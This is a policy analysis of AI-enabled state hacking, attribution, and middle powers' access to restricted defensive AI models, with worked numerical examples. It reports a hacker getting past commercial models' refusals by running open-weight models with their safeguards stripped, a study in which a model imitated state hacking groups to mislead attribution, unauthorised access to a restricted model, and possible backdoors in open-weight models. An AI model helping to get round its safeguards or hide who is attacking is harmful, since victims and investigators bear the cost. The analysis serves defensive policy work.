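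In an invented example, a great power's hackers consider 1,000 organisations in a rival state and 1,000 in an uncommitted country.

| Value to the attacker | Rival state | Uncommitted country | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least $250,000 | 300 | 20 | 15 to 1 |
| At least $5,000 | 800 | 500 | 1.6 to 1 |

When hacking gets cheaper, the uncommitted country's share of the organisations worth attacking rises from about 6% (20 of 320) to about 38% (500 of 1,300). Its alignment hasn't changed, and the attacker is still less interested in its organisations than in the rival's, but that lower interest now keeps far fewer of them from being chosen as targets.

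The 480 new targets in the uncommitted country are worth less to the attacker than the original 20, but hacking them may not do proportionally less harm to the country. A foreign service might have only a passing interest in a population register that matters a great deal to the people listed in it.

The example also depends on how the organisations' values are spread. If the other 980 organisations in the uncommitted country were all worth less than $5,000, the lower cost would add none of them to the target list. The attacker's budget matters too. With $5 million, the attacker could afford 100 intrusions at the old cost and might use them all on the rival. At the new cost, it could afford 5,000, more than enough to try every organisation worth attacking.

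AI may raise an attack's chance of success as well as cut its cost. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) points out that attackers who spend more are more likely to get in, but the extra spending may exceed the gain. AI raises the success rate for each dollar spent. If the chance of success in the example doubled to 40%, the minimum value would fall from $5,000 to $2,500.

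*Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) states the same condition from the defender's side. Attacking becomes unprofitable when the chance of blocking an attempt exceeds 1 − (cost of the attempt ÷ value of the target). For a target worth $250,000, that threshold is 80% when an attempt costs $50,000 and 99.6% when it costs $1,000, a rate few ministries could reach.

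### What else could limit a target list

The argument depends on the assumption that target lists are short because of the cost of breaking in. Other factors might keep them short, in which case cheaper hacking would add fewer countries.

Analysts have to read what the hackers steal. Suppose their time costs $20,000 per successful intrusion. The minimum value that justifies an intrusion is then $270,000 at the old hacking cost and $25,000 at the new one. Reading makes up about 7% of the old minimum but 80% of the new one, so even free hacking would add few more targets unless reading became cheaper too.

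Acronis' *BOSSAI* describes a lone operator in Taiwan who used 12 AI agents against hundreds of organisations in eleven countries. The agents sometimes produced more material than one person could handle. They also passed over a Honduran military base because they judged it outside their instructions. Murphy and Stone argue that AI can also pick out the most valuable parts of the stolen data, as it did for the Russian-speaking operator that Anthropic caught. An intelligence service also has many more people to read stolen data than a lone operator does, so a shortage of analysts would probably slow the growth of target lists rather than stop it.

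Fear of exposure could be a stronger limit. Recorded Future's *Cyber on the Geopolitical Battlefield* observes that the most capable states invest heavily in avoiding detection and attribution because exposure has serious political consequences. AI doesn't reduce those consequences, and more intrusions mean more chances of getting caught. A state has little goodwill to lose with an open rival but may have a lot to lose with a country it is courting. Suppose an attempt costs $1,000 and has a 20% chance of success. Suppose also that 5% of attempts become known, and that each of these loses the attacker goodwill worth $200,000 in the uncommitted country and nothing in the rival state. A target in the uncommitted country would then have to be worth at least ($1,000 + $10,000) ÷ 0.2 = $55,000 to justify an attempt, against $5,000 in the rival state. In this case good relations with the attacker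 protect a country, although a hedging government loses some of that protection by keeping quiet about intrusions.

A state might also spend its savings on attacking its main rival more thoroughly. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models nine kinds of attack, and in its results AI generally increases the number of attacks but reduces it for the most capable espionage groups. The results are meant as illustrations rather than forecasts. The study's human experts worked only on ransomware against smaller companies, so the espionage result probably relies on an AI model's estimates.

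The evidence is better for Taiwan, which was already one of Beijing's main targets. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) cites a finding by the Taiwanese security company TeamT5 that Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after giving some of the work to DeepSeek and other open models. It also describes a July 2026 operation in which up to eight AI agents attacked 21 Taiwanese government systems over four days. They got into at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records, then turned to the nuclear safety agency and several energy companies. Taiwan's government confirmed an intrusion by AI agents but did not say who was responsible. TeamT5 knows Taiwan best, so it would be more likely to notice extra attacks there than in Peru.

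Each explanation predicts something different about target lists after hacking becomes cheaper.

| Main limit on the target list | Expected change |
|---|---|
| Cost of getting in | A larger share of victims in uncommitted countries, and less important victims everywhere |
| Analysts' time | Many break-ins, with little theft after most of them |
| Fear of exposure | More victims in hostile countries, few more in friendly ones |
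| Demand for the main rival's secrets | The same organisations, hacked more often and more thoroughly |

### What the October 2026 list shows

Vapor Panda's target list, which includes more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, is the best-known one to compare with these predictions. Zorz (2026), in *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks*, notes that the list grew along with the group's first known use of AI. CrowdStrike, quoted in The Hacker News, thinks AI let a small team pursue more targets without "a wholesale shift" in its mission. We would expect this if the group had been limited by its hackers' working time.

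The list is much less informative about uncommitted countries. The publicly known victim countries are the United States, Belgium, the Philippines and Greece, which all belong to the American bloc. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) reports extensive intrusions at two Latin American foreign ministries, a likely one at a third, and another at an interior ministry in the Middle East. Some of these ministries may be in uncommitted countries, but CrowdStrike has not named the countries, so nobody outside the company can calculate the uncommitted countries' share of the victims, which is the number that matters most for the argument. That share would also have to be compared with the share from before 17 October, when the group started using ARTEX.

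The most prominent targets don't show whether cheaper hacking lengthened the group's target list either, because a foreign ministry or a president's office would have been worth attacking before. If the group had started attacking less important organisations, they would be among the many that CrowdStrike has not described. CrowdStrike confirmed activity after the break-in at only nine organisations. The group may have had too few analysts to follow up on more break-ins, or CrowdStrike may have seen only part of the activity. The group used a lot of computing in a single intrusion, which suggests that it also pursued some targets in depth.

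The list comes from a single control server over 11 days, and the group may have had others. Bot Mutiny notes that the early reports cited no confirmation from any government or victim, and that the operators told their agents to look for computers without CrowdStrike's protection. A government that reports nothing may still have been hacked. Greece's foreign ministry learned from a third party that hackers were reading its email, according to *Grèce : des pirates liés à la Chine ont lu les e-mails* (Baros, 2026), which cites the newspaper Kathimerini. Unit 42's findings in 37 countries show that very wide target lists predate this campaign.

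A smaller campaign that Zorz describes fits the argument better. Kaspersky found Chinese-speaking operators attacking educational institutions in several African and Latin American countries. The operators broke in by hand, then installed an AI agent, which took over administrators' accounts within three to four days. Universities in these regions are the kind of targets that cheaper hacking should add. But Kaspersky didn't link the campaign to any known group, so the operators may have been criminals. Similar universities may also have been targets before AI.

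### Regional rivals and smaller states

Cheaper hacking can also add attackers, because it lowers the fixed cost that, in Akoto's theory, keeps many states from hacking. Suppose a smaller state has 40 targets in a neighbouring country, worth $200,000 each on average, and a 20% chance of getting into each one every year. It could expect to gain 40 × 0.2 × $200,000 = $1.6 million a year. The state wouldn't start hacking if it needed a unit costing $3 million a year, but it would if five people with AI agents could do the work for $500,000.

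Some smaller states were hacking well before AI agents could. In 2025, Recorded Future identified at least 20 hacking groups in 13 countries other than China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Territorial disputes drove nearly two-thirds of the activity it observed outside those four countries. The company includes volunteer hackers whose links with their governments are unclear, and it believes that many more countries spy undetected. It doesn't say that AI caused any of this activity, so the count indicates only who might benefit from AI.

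Recorded Future's examples have little to do with great-power alignment. Thai and Cambodian hackers attacked each other's websites and leaked each other's data after a border conflict in 2025. Pro-Algerian hackers leaked the personal and financial data of millions of Moroccans, and Moroccan hackers retaliated against Algerian government and education bodies. A group linked to the United Arab Emirates targeted a defence organisation in Türkiye, although Türkiye is a NATO member and the Emirates host American forces. Groups linked to India have traditionally targeted its neighbours, but they spied on European diplomats much more in 2024.

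Kaspersky ICS CERT (2026) also reports new players, some of them associated with unexpected countries. Its agreement with Recorded Future is useful support because Kaspersky is Russian and Recorded Future is American, so they probably have quite different customers. An uncommitted country with a disputed border should therefore count its neighbour among its likely attackers, however carefully it balances the United States and China. Some smaller states also hack in support of a bloc. ESET's *APT Activity Report April 2026* (2026) finds that groups aligned with Belarus increasingly follow Russia's war priorities, so a country that offends Russia may attract Belarusian hackers too.

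States can already buy hacking tools they can't build. CERT-EU, which defends the European Union's institutions against cyberattacks, cites press reports that Morocco's intelligence service used the commercial spyware Pegasus against European politicians and journalists. A spyware company can cut off a customer, and its government can refuse an export licence. But once somebody has downloaded an open-weight AI model, neither its developer nor a government can restrict access in these ways.

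Acronis' case shows how limited open-weight models still were in late 2026. The commercial models the operator used, including Chinese ones, repeatedly refused to carry out attacks. He then ran models on his own computers with their safeguards removed, and Acronis found that these were less effective and often made mistakes. A government could afford much better computers than he had, and open-weight models are improving quickly.

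### Why skill no longer identifies the attacker

The students in Hunan showed that skilled hacking is no longer good evidence that a state was responsible. Murphy and Stone argue that AI also weakens investigators' other clues, such as a group's habitual tools and working hours, because it can write new tools for each attack and run around the clock.

In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could imitate particular state hacking groups. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 public descriptions of five Russian, Chinese and North Korean groups and ran 20 simulated attacks against an AI defender. All ten attacks on a company network succeeded, while the ten on a better-partitioned military network failed or stalled. In the early stages, the model behaved much the same whichever group it was imitating. In the successful attacks, 55% to 80% of its recorded actions,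 depending on the group, matched that group's publicly documented behaviour.

An investigator who caught the intruder early would therefore have had little evidence for choosing among the five groups, and one who caught it late might have blamed the wrong one. The model didn't reproduce the groups' custom-made software or their ways of hiding. Many of the recorded actions are common to several groups, so an 80% match with one group doesn't show that an investigator would have blamed that group over the others. Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes AI security products.

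Real attacks can also be hard to attribute. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) describes a data theft by an attacker the company couldn't identify, who used ARTEX, the same tool as Vapor Panda. ARTEX's developer withdrew it on 8 October, but the FBI warned that copies and a paid edition were still in use, according to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026). The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) reports on three more AI-aided operations against Japan. Researchers at TrendAI found no evidence that the three shared an operator and have not publicly linked any of them to a state.

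Poor skill is also weak evidence that a state was not involved. Cybersecurity Help's *Suspected Russian GreyVibe group targets Ukraine with AI-created phishing and fake sites* describes a large campaign that matched Russia's interests but lacked the sophistication investigators expect of state hackers. The security company WithSecure found signs that the group included current or former criminals, and the group's relationship with the Russian state is unclear.

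*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) points out that the victim and the company that runs the model each hold only part of the evidence. In its example, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in 2026. Hugging Face could see what the agent did but not who was running it. OpenAI had separately noticed strange activity in one of its own tests, and the two companies identified the source only when they connected their investigations. If hackers run an open-weight model on their own computers, there is no such company to ask. Lee adds that Chinese AI companies don't report criminal misuse of their models.

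Investigators can still trace AI-run operations, as the Vapor Panda case shows. The operators occasionally left their server exposed, which let CrowdStrike recover records of their instructions, written in Chinese and stamped with China's time zone. Acronis and TrendAI also worked from systems that hackers had left open. More careful hackers would leave less evidence, so the known cases probably make AI-run operations look easier to trace than they are.

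AI may also help the investigators. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) estimates that a single well-supported attribution takes weeks of expert work, partly because attackers plant false clues and reuse other groups' tools. AI agents that gather and cross-check the evidence could make it possible to attribute many more incidents with much less expert work. That would help countries with few specialists most, and the number of attributed attacks could rise even if the most careful attackers became harder to find.

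### What happens to an ally's promise

An ally can retaliate only if it knows whom to blame. Suppose disabling a port would be worth $2 million to an attacker, and retaliation by the victim's ally would cost the attacker $10 million. When the ally is sure who was responsible, it retaliates half the time. If it is sure in 60% of cases, the attacker's expected punishment is 0.6 × 0.5 × $10 million = $3 million, and the attack isn't worth it. If it is sure in only 20% of cases, the expected punishment falls to $1 million under the same treaty, and the attack becomes worthwhile.

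An uncommitted country has no such promise to lose, so weaker attribution narrows the gap in protection between it and an ally. The effect should be small for espionage, because governments seldom retaliate for spying even when they know who did it. It matters more for disruptive attacks, though the motive for these is often clearer, which makes the attacker easier to identify. Albania, for example, blamed Iran less than eight weeks after the attack on its government systems.

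Accusing the wrong country of an attack could be worse than accusing no one. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that it may become impossible to identify attackers with confidence, and that AI-enabled operations short of war could turn a minor crisis into a major conflict. If a third country can imitate Russian or Chinese hackers, an ally has good reason to demand more proof before it responds. The delay would help a real attacker, who could disrupt a port during a crisis and expect the crisis to end before the argument over who was responsible. A government negotiating a defence agreement should therefore ask how confident its ally would need to be before responding, and whether the ally would share its evidence.

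## Which defensive AI the country can get

An alliance can bring technology as well as promises of retaliation. The strongest AI models for finding weaknesses in software come from a few American companies, which give only approved users access to the models' full capabilities. A country's exposure therefore depends partly on whether its government and companies have been approved, and how early.

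### What a few months are worth

A model that can find a software weakness for an attacker can find the same weakness for the software's owner. With equal tools the owner has the advantage, according to the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets. The owner can fix the weakness for good and can let the model read source code that attackers may not have.

Late access can cancel this advantage. Suppose a ministry's own software contains 600 serious weaknesses that a new model can find. Its staff can fix 100 a month, and attackers will have an equally good model in six months. A ministry that gets access at once can fix all 600 in time. One that gets access five months late will have fixed only 100 when attackers get their model.

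Countries without access to defensive AI still benefit when others check the software they share. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the example of a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system used to run firewalls. Its maintainers have since fixed the flaw for users everywhere. Access matters most for software that nobody abroad will check, such as a tax system written by a local contractor.

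Countries that install updates slowly gain less from other people's fixes, because attackers can use a published fix to find the weakness it repairs. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* puts the usual delay between a fix and its installation at weeks to months, while AI may need only minutes or hours to turn a newly found weakness into an attack.

Access is also of little use without people to act on the results. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the first 50 or so organisations with access to the company's restricted model had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. By then the bottleneck was checking, reporting and fixing them.

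### How the companies choose

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release. Anthropic named eleven partners, all American, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and offered up to $100 million worth of free use.

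Anthropic chose members mainly for the reach of their software. When it expanded the project in June, it estimated that for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Selecting for reach doesn't take alliances into account, but it favours large software makers, banks and infrastructure companies, many of them in the United States or its richer allies.

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 to check identities automatically, so that its models' safeguards would interrupt approved security work less often. It doesn't approve every applicant, and considers who they are, the risks, the intended use, and whether they can strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies* reports that OpenAI opened the programme to governments without specifying which ones, though OpenAI's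 action plan refers to the "US and its allies".

The US government also influenced the choice. Within weeks of Glasswing's launch, the White House blocked a plan to expand it from about 50 organisations to 120, according to ORF Middle East, the Dubai branch of an Indian think tank. Officials cited national security and a shortage of computing power.

### The order of 12 June

On 2 June 2026 the White House published an executive order asking AI developers to let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before trusted partners received them. Participation was voluntary. On the same day Anthropic announced it would extend Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. A week later it publicly released Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos but with extra safeguards.

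On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company now needed a licence to export its Mythos and Fable models or to give any foreign person access to them, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by disabling Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer.

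Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that Amazon and other companies had warned that users could get around the safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objects that the demonstration the company had reviewed found only a few minor flaws, which were already known and which other public models could also find.

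On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 approved companies and institutions (Fatimah, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, 2026). All of them were American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a provision that also let their foreign employees use the model. A Japanese engineer at an approved American company could therefore use Mythos 5 while Japan's government could not.

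Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June. The German broadcaster DW reports that in return Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on rules for releasing these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to impose the controls again. According to Fortune (2026), he also said that officials had spent two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Fable 5 became available again worldwide, but Anthropic was still coordinating with the government about giving Mythos to more organisations.

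The order made no exception for allies, so a Canadian official lost access just as a Chinese one would have. Most Americans lost it too. Anthropic's other models kept working, so some foreign partners may have kept the older Mythos Preview, although Chatham House counts defenders in partner countries among those shut out. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*, reported that parts of the US National Security Agency had also lost the model, amid a separate dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

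The approved American organisations were without Mythos 5 for 14 days and everyone else for at least 18. This probably did little damage, because repairs already made stay in place and many security teams have a backlog of known weaknesses to work through. If the ministry in the example above had no backlog, it would have fixed about 60 fewer weaknesses in 18 days. Losing the model during a major attack would be much worse, and a foreign government has no say in when Washington acts.

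A supplier's promise may not help much either. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, Microsoft has promised its European customers that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its services there. Anthropic publicly disputed the June order but obeyed it the same day. A lawsuit would have protected its foreign customers only if a court had suspended the order within days.

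### Who got access, and when

Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview in April and was for some time the model's only known user outside the United States. On 5 May, a Singaporean minister told parliament that the government had no direct access to the model and warned against assuming that Singapore would always get new models early.

The June expansion gave many more countries access to the model. Financial Times' *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries* attributes a list of fourteen to a person familiar with the matter: Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, India, Switzerland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands and Sweden. In India, a single-digit number of public and private organisations received access, according to Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), and nobody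 has named them.

Government cyber agencies often waited longer. The American agency, CISA, got full access to Mythos Preview only around 10 June, about two months after Anthropic announced the model, according to DiMolfetta's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). The EU's agency, ENISA, had Mythos 5 by 10 September and already had OpenAI's latest models (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). India's agency, CERT-In, followed in the autumn. Officials confirmed its access on 3 November and said they would start slowly so that "the cure should not be worse than the problem" (Free Press Journal, *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos*, 2026).

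| Who | Tie to the United States | Access to Anthropic's restricted models |
|---|---|---|
| About 50 organisations, mostly American | Own country | 7 April |
| Britain's AISI | Treaty ally | April, for testing |
| Singapore's government | Security partner without a mutual defence treaty | None as of 5 May |
| Organisations in Japan, South Korea, Australia, Canada and seven European countries | Treaty allies | Announced 2 June |
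| Organisations in New Zealand | Five Eyes intelligence partner | Announced 2 June |
| Organisations in Switzerland | None (neutral) | Announced 2 June |
| Fewer than ten organisations in India | Partner without a mutual defence treaty | Announced 2 June |
| CISA | Own government | About 10 June |
| ENISA | Agency of the EU, most of whose members are treaty allies | Confirmed 10 September |
| CERT-In | Agency of a partner without a mutual defence treaty | Confirmed 3 November |

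The June dates are announcement dates. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, and the order came ten days after the announcement. The Financial Times reported on 2 June that ENISA had been given access, but the EU did not confirm this until September. India's top technology official said on 13 July that the government was still negotiating with Washington and Anthropic and that American export restrictions were an obstacle. A country on the list may therefore have waited weeks or months to use the model.

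### Alignment, market size or the company's choice

Twelve of the fourteen countries belong to the American bloc, which suggests that alignment matters. But two uncommitted countries, Switzerland and India, got access at the same time as Japan and France. Poland, a NATO member that suffered a destructive cyberattack in December 2025, isn't on the list. The list comes from one unnamed person and may be incomplete, so Poland's absence is only weak evidence.

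Market size explains some of the choices better. India has 1.4 billion people and a very large software industry, while Poland has under 40 million people. But market size doesn't explain the choice of New Zealand, which has about 5 million. Singapore has slightly more people and is a major financial centre, yet its government had no access in May and it isn't among the fourteen. The obvious difference is that New Zealand belongs to Five Eyes, but this is a comparison of only two countries.

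Belgium probably has its place because of two companies headquartered there, the payments network Swift and the securities firm Euroclear, which joined in June. An attack on either could disrupt banks in most of the world, and Anthropic chooses members based on the potential for this kind of harm. The same test would bring in Swiss banks and large Indian software firms regardless of their governments' foreign policy.

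Anthropic also had commercial reasons to expand. The day before the June announcement, it had filed for a public share sale that could value the company at more than $1 trillion. Banks, regulators and governments around the world were asking for access.

Anthropic's choice of important organisations, within limits set by the US government, seems to best explain the order of access. Alignment probably makes American officials less likely to object, but it didn't automatically give allied governments access. National agencies don't usually maintain software that 100 million people depend on, so Anthropic's test would have placed them behind companies like Samsung. AISI is an exception because it had the skills to test the model. Its early access helped British officials understand the danger, but AISI didn't use it to check British ministries' software for weaknesses.

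### Applying since October

On 6 October 2026 Anthropic opened applications for a larger scheme with three levels of access and moved the Glasswing members to the top level. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the conditions as of December. All three levels include Mythos 5.2, a model available only to approved users.

| Level | Main uses | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|
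| Defense Access | Responding to intrusions, analysing malicious software, checking weaknesses | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised simulated attacks | Two weeks, but longer at present |
| Specialized Access | Simulated attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank payments | None |

The published conditions for access don't include nationality or alliances. For the first level, an organisation must prove its identity, describe its security work and protect its accounts well. From 15 December, Anthropic will require stronger protection against stolen logins. These rules are sensible for a dangerous tool, but the badly run ministries that most need help may be the least able to meet them.

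Alignment could still matter at the top level of access, because Anthropic reviews every application for it in depth with the US government. A power company in an uncommitted country can get everyday defensive help without this review, but if it wants the widest permission to test its grid, American officials will learn of its plans. Anthropic also requires most users to let it keep their data so that it can watch for misuse. A government worried about American espionage would be giving an American company a record of its search for its own weaknesses.

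A country can also get help indirectly, through security companies. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that Anthropic began offering the model's abilities this way in August. Under the December conditions, an approved company's staff may use Claude to check a customer's systems, but the customer sees only the finished results. This suits a ministry with no specialists, though the security company also learns about the ministry's weaknesses.

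### Whether a closer alliance would secure access

*In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), published by the British think tank Chatham House nine days before the June order, argues that alignment does not guarantee access to the best models in a crisis. It accepts that there is a case for choosing a side, since the next big advance will probably come from the United States or China, and a country could offer data, energy or special treatment in return for access. But it would prefer middle powers to share information about threats, set up joint emergency teams and negotiate with the AI companies together. The companies need these countries' trust as customers and have an interest in avoiding large-scale disruption.

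The order of 12 June strongly supports the warning about alignment, but the evidence for coordination is weaker. European leaders met President Trump and the heads of AI companies at the G7 summit that month, but RUSI reports that they didn't discuss the order and that the meeting produced nothing conclusive. ENISA later got Mythos 5 after the EU negotiated as a whole, about two months before CERT-In got it. This modestly supports negotiating as a group, although most EU members are also American allies.

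In the newsletter essay *Cut Off*, Leicht proposes a different bargain. An ally would offer American companies land and cheap energy for data centres in return for guaranteed access to their best models. If a company broke its promise, the ally could cut off the power, leaving the company with an expensive, useless building. If the US government tried to restrict access, it would face angry American companies with money at stake.

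Leicht expects access to stay scarce even without security fears. Every use of a large AI model takes computing power that somebody else could have used, whereas ordinary software costs almost nothing to supply to one more customer. He also expects Washington to use access as leverage in other disputes, as it has used intelligence sharing in trade talks.

The disagreement is about whether business interests would restrain Washington. In June, the order lasted 18 days even though Fable 5 had hundreds of millions of users. Amazon, which builds many of the data centres in question, was among the companies that gave warnings before the order. A contract could make companies lobby harder, but it couldn't stop the government from giving them an order. Chatham House also sees only a weak link between hosting AI infrastructure and better cyber defence.

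### Whether restriction protects anyone

RUSI, a British defence think tank, accepts that there are good reasons to vet users and release powerful models in stages, but it objects to how companies and the US government decide who gets access. It foresees three effects. The rules become fragmented because each company sets its own, often with no clear standard or right of appeal. Countries other than the United States are left out. The companies also risk capture by the US government, because each negotiates alone and has little power to refuse what Washington wants.

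Capture is the most serious of these for a middle power. If Anthropic alone set its terms, a foreign government could judge them by the company's record and commercial interests. Since June, it also has to predict what American officials will ask of the company next year. RUSI contrasts this with the EU's AI Act, which gives regulators published legal powers to examine general-purpose models. But those powers only let regulators supervise the companies, and don't entitle a European ministry to use a model to defend itself.

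R Street opposes the restrictions because attackers will carry on with other models while many defenders wait for permission. It cites tests by the security startup Aisle in which all eight cheap open-weight models detected a flaw that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. One of them cost $0.11 per million tokens, while Mythos Preview costs $25 per million input tokens. Outsiders can also get around restrictions. Just Security notes that at least one group got unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's suppliers.

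The Aisle result is less striking than it sounds. Aisle gave the models the relevant code, so it had already done much of the searching. It also sells help with fixing flaws, so it benefits from the attention. R Street's own figures show that the restricted model, Mythos Preview, was better. It succeeded 83.1% of the time on CyberGym, a test based on known weaknesses in real software, while the best public Claude model succeeded 66.6% of the time, so a defender with the public model would have failed about twice as often.

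The attacks investigators have documented so far partly support both sides. Vapor Panda's hackers turned to another model, DeepSeek, as R Street would expect. But none of the hacking cases Anthropic described in 2026 involved its strongest models, so the restrictions may have kept those from some attackers. An excluded country also gets some of this protection, but it has to defend itself with the same second-best models the attackers use.

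### Open-weight and Chinese models as a substitute

*India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026), a story by the Indian news agency IANS, reports that CERT-In set up a "war room" to search software for weaknesses with other models instead of waiting for Mythos. The government estimated that these models had 60% to 70% of Mythos's ability. IANS doesn't name the models or explain the estimate, so the figure is probably a rough judgement.

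If the figure meant that the substitutes found 65% of what Mythos would find, the ministry with 600 weaknesses would learn of 390. Fixing those at 100 a month would take its staff almost four months, about as long as CERT-In waited between that July report and the November confirmation. Until they finished, Mythos would have been little extra help. A ministry able to fix 300 a month would run out of known weaknesses to fix in under six weeks. The 210 weaknesses that the substitutes missed would probably be the hardest to find, so an attacker with a stronger model would be largely alone in finding them.

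Open-weight models are the hardest substitute for a foreign government to take away. A ministry can run one on its own computers, so its code stays in the country. They are also cheap. ORF Middle East reports that DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model, is priced at about a seventh as much as a leading Claude model, and that American government testers judged it about eight months behind the best American models.

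If the eight-month gap held and applied to security work, open-weight models would reach the level of Mythos Preview around 7 December 2026. In June, Anthropic similarly expected many other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months. A country that relied on open-weight models would get this ability at the same time as any hacker who wanted it.

A country that downloads a model is still dependent in some ways. ORF Middle East points out that developers of open-weight models don't release their training data and methods, so users can't rule out hidden faults or backdoors. The developer may also not publish its next model, which would leave the country with an ageing one. Beijing, like Washington, is prepared to intervene in its AI industry. In April 2026 it ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, an AI startup that had moved its headquarters from China to Singapore.

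A country that uses Chinese models could also lose goodwill in Washington. ORF Middle East expects American officials to examine companies that build on these models much as they examined buyers of Huawei's network equipment. If so, an uncommitted country that turns to a Chinese model because it can't get an American one might find American models even harder to get later.

Some countries are trying to avoid both suppliers. In Britain, which had the earliest foreign access to Mythos, a group of companies including BAE Systems has announced plans for a national frontier model. The Japanese company Sakana AI says Fugu, a system it designed to work around export controls, performs as well as Mythos and Fable. RUSI lists regional projects in Latin America, Southeast Asia, Africa and the Middle East, but doubts that such efforts can bring full independence. Singapore's national programme builds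 on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

A ministry that uses AI to check its software can run an American model and a Chinese one on the same code and compare the results. If one supplier had built its model to overlook a particular weakness, the other supplier would have no reason to hide it, although both models might miss it by accident. The buyers of Crypto AG's rigged machines had no rival product that would have exposed the fault. The ministry could run the Chinese model on its own computers, but the American company would keep a record of whatever the ministry sent it.

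## Assessing one country under three positions

An analyst advising a cabinet has to assess the likely attackers, the effect of AI and the country's access to defensive models together, and repeat the same steps for each position the country might take.

1. List the governments that might hack the country, including friendly ones, and what each would want.
2. Estimate how many serious attempts each would make in a year.
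3. Estimate the share of those attempts that would succeed.
4. Weigh the harm a success would do, with separate figures for theft and disruption.
5. Repeat all four steps for every position.

The example below applies these steps to an invented middle power. All the figures are invented too, and serve only to show the method.

### Attackers, attempts and successes

The country has a deep-water port, an old power grid and copper mines that supply both blocs. Bloc A has offered it a defence agreement, and bloc B has offered to build its mobile network and train its army. It can accept either offer or decline both.

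| Position | What A's hackers want | What B's hackers want |
|---|---|---|
| A's ally | Its trade policy and its dealings with B | A's military plans, and access to the port and grid in case of war |
| Uncommitted | What B has offered, and how the cabinet will decide | What A has offered, and how the cabinet will decide |
| B's partner | B's military plans, and access to the port and grid in case of war | Its trade policy and its dealings with A |

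The analyst then has to define a serious attempt. Here it means that hackers try to get into a particular organisation and would try again if they failed. Scans for weak points don't count. Axios reports that in November 2025 the group behind the 37-country campaign was looking for weak points at Australia's Treasury, Afghanistan's finance ministry and the office of Nepal's prime minister. The group scanned most of the world that winter, so counting scans would make nearly every country look equally exposed.

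| Position | Attempts from A | Attempts from B | Success rate | Intrusions a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's ally | 5 | 40 | 10% | 4.5 |
| Uncommitted | 20 | 25 | 15% | 6.75 |
| B's partner | 40 | 8 | 15% | 7.2 |

The ally and the uncommitted country both face 45 attempts a year. The agreement with A changes who makes the attempts but not how many there are, so the ally's only advantage is that fewer of them succeed. The lower success rate is based on the assumption that A trains the country's defenders and shares warnings with them, and that B does less for its own partner.

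Accounting for a hostile neighbour would require another column. If the neighbour made ten attempts a year whichever position the country took, the three results would be 5.5, 8.25 and 8.7, in the same order as before.

### Adding AI

Suppose AI triples every figure for attempts. CrowdStrike detected roughly that rise in attacks by AI agents between September and October 2026, though better detection may explain part of it. Suppose also that the ally gets early defensive access, which cuts the success rate of attacks against it to 5%.

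| Assumption | A's ally | Uncommitted | B's partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 4.5 | 6.75 | 7.2 |
| AI triples attempts, and only the ally gets useful defensive access | 6.75 | 20.25 | 21.6 |
| AI triples attempts, and defensive access makes no difference | 13.5 | 20.25 | 21.6 |
| Before AI, with B helping its partner as much as A helps its ally | 4.5 | 6.75 | 4.8 |

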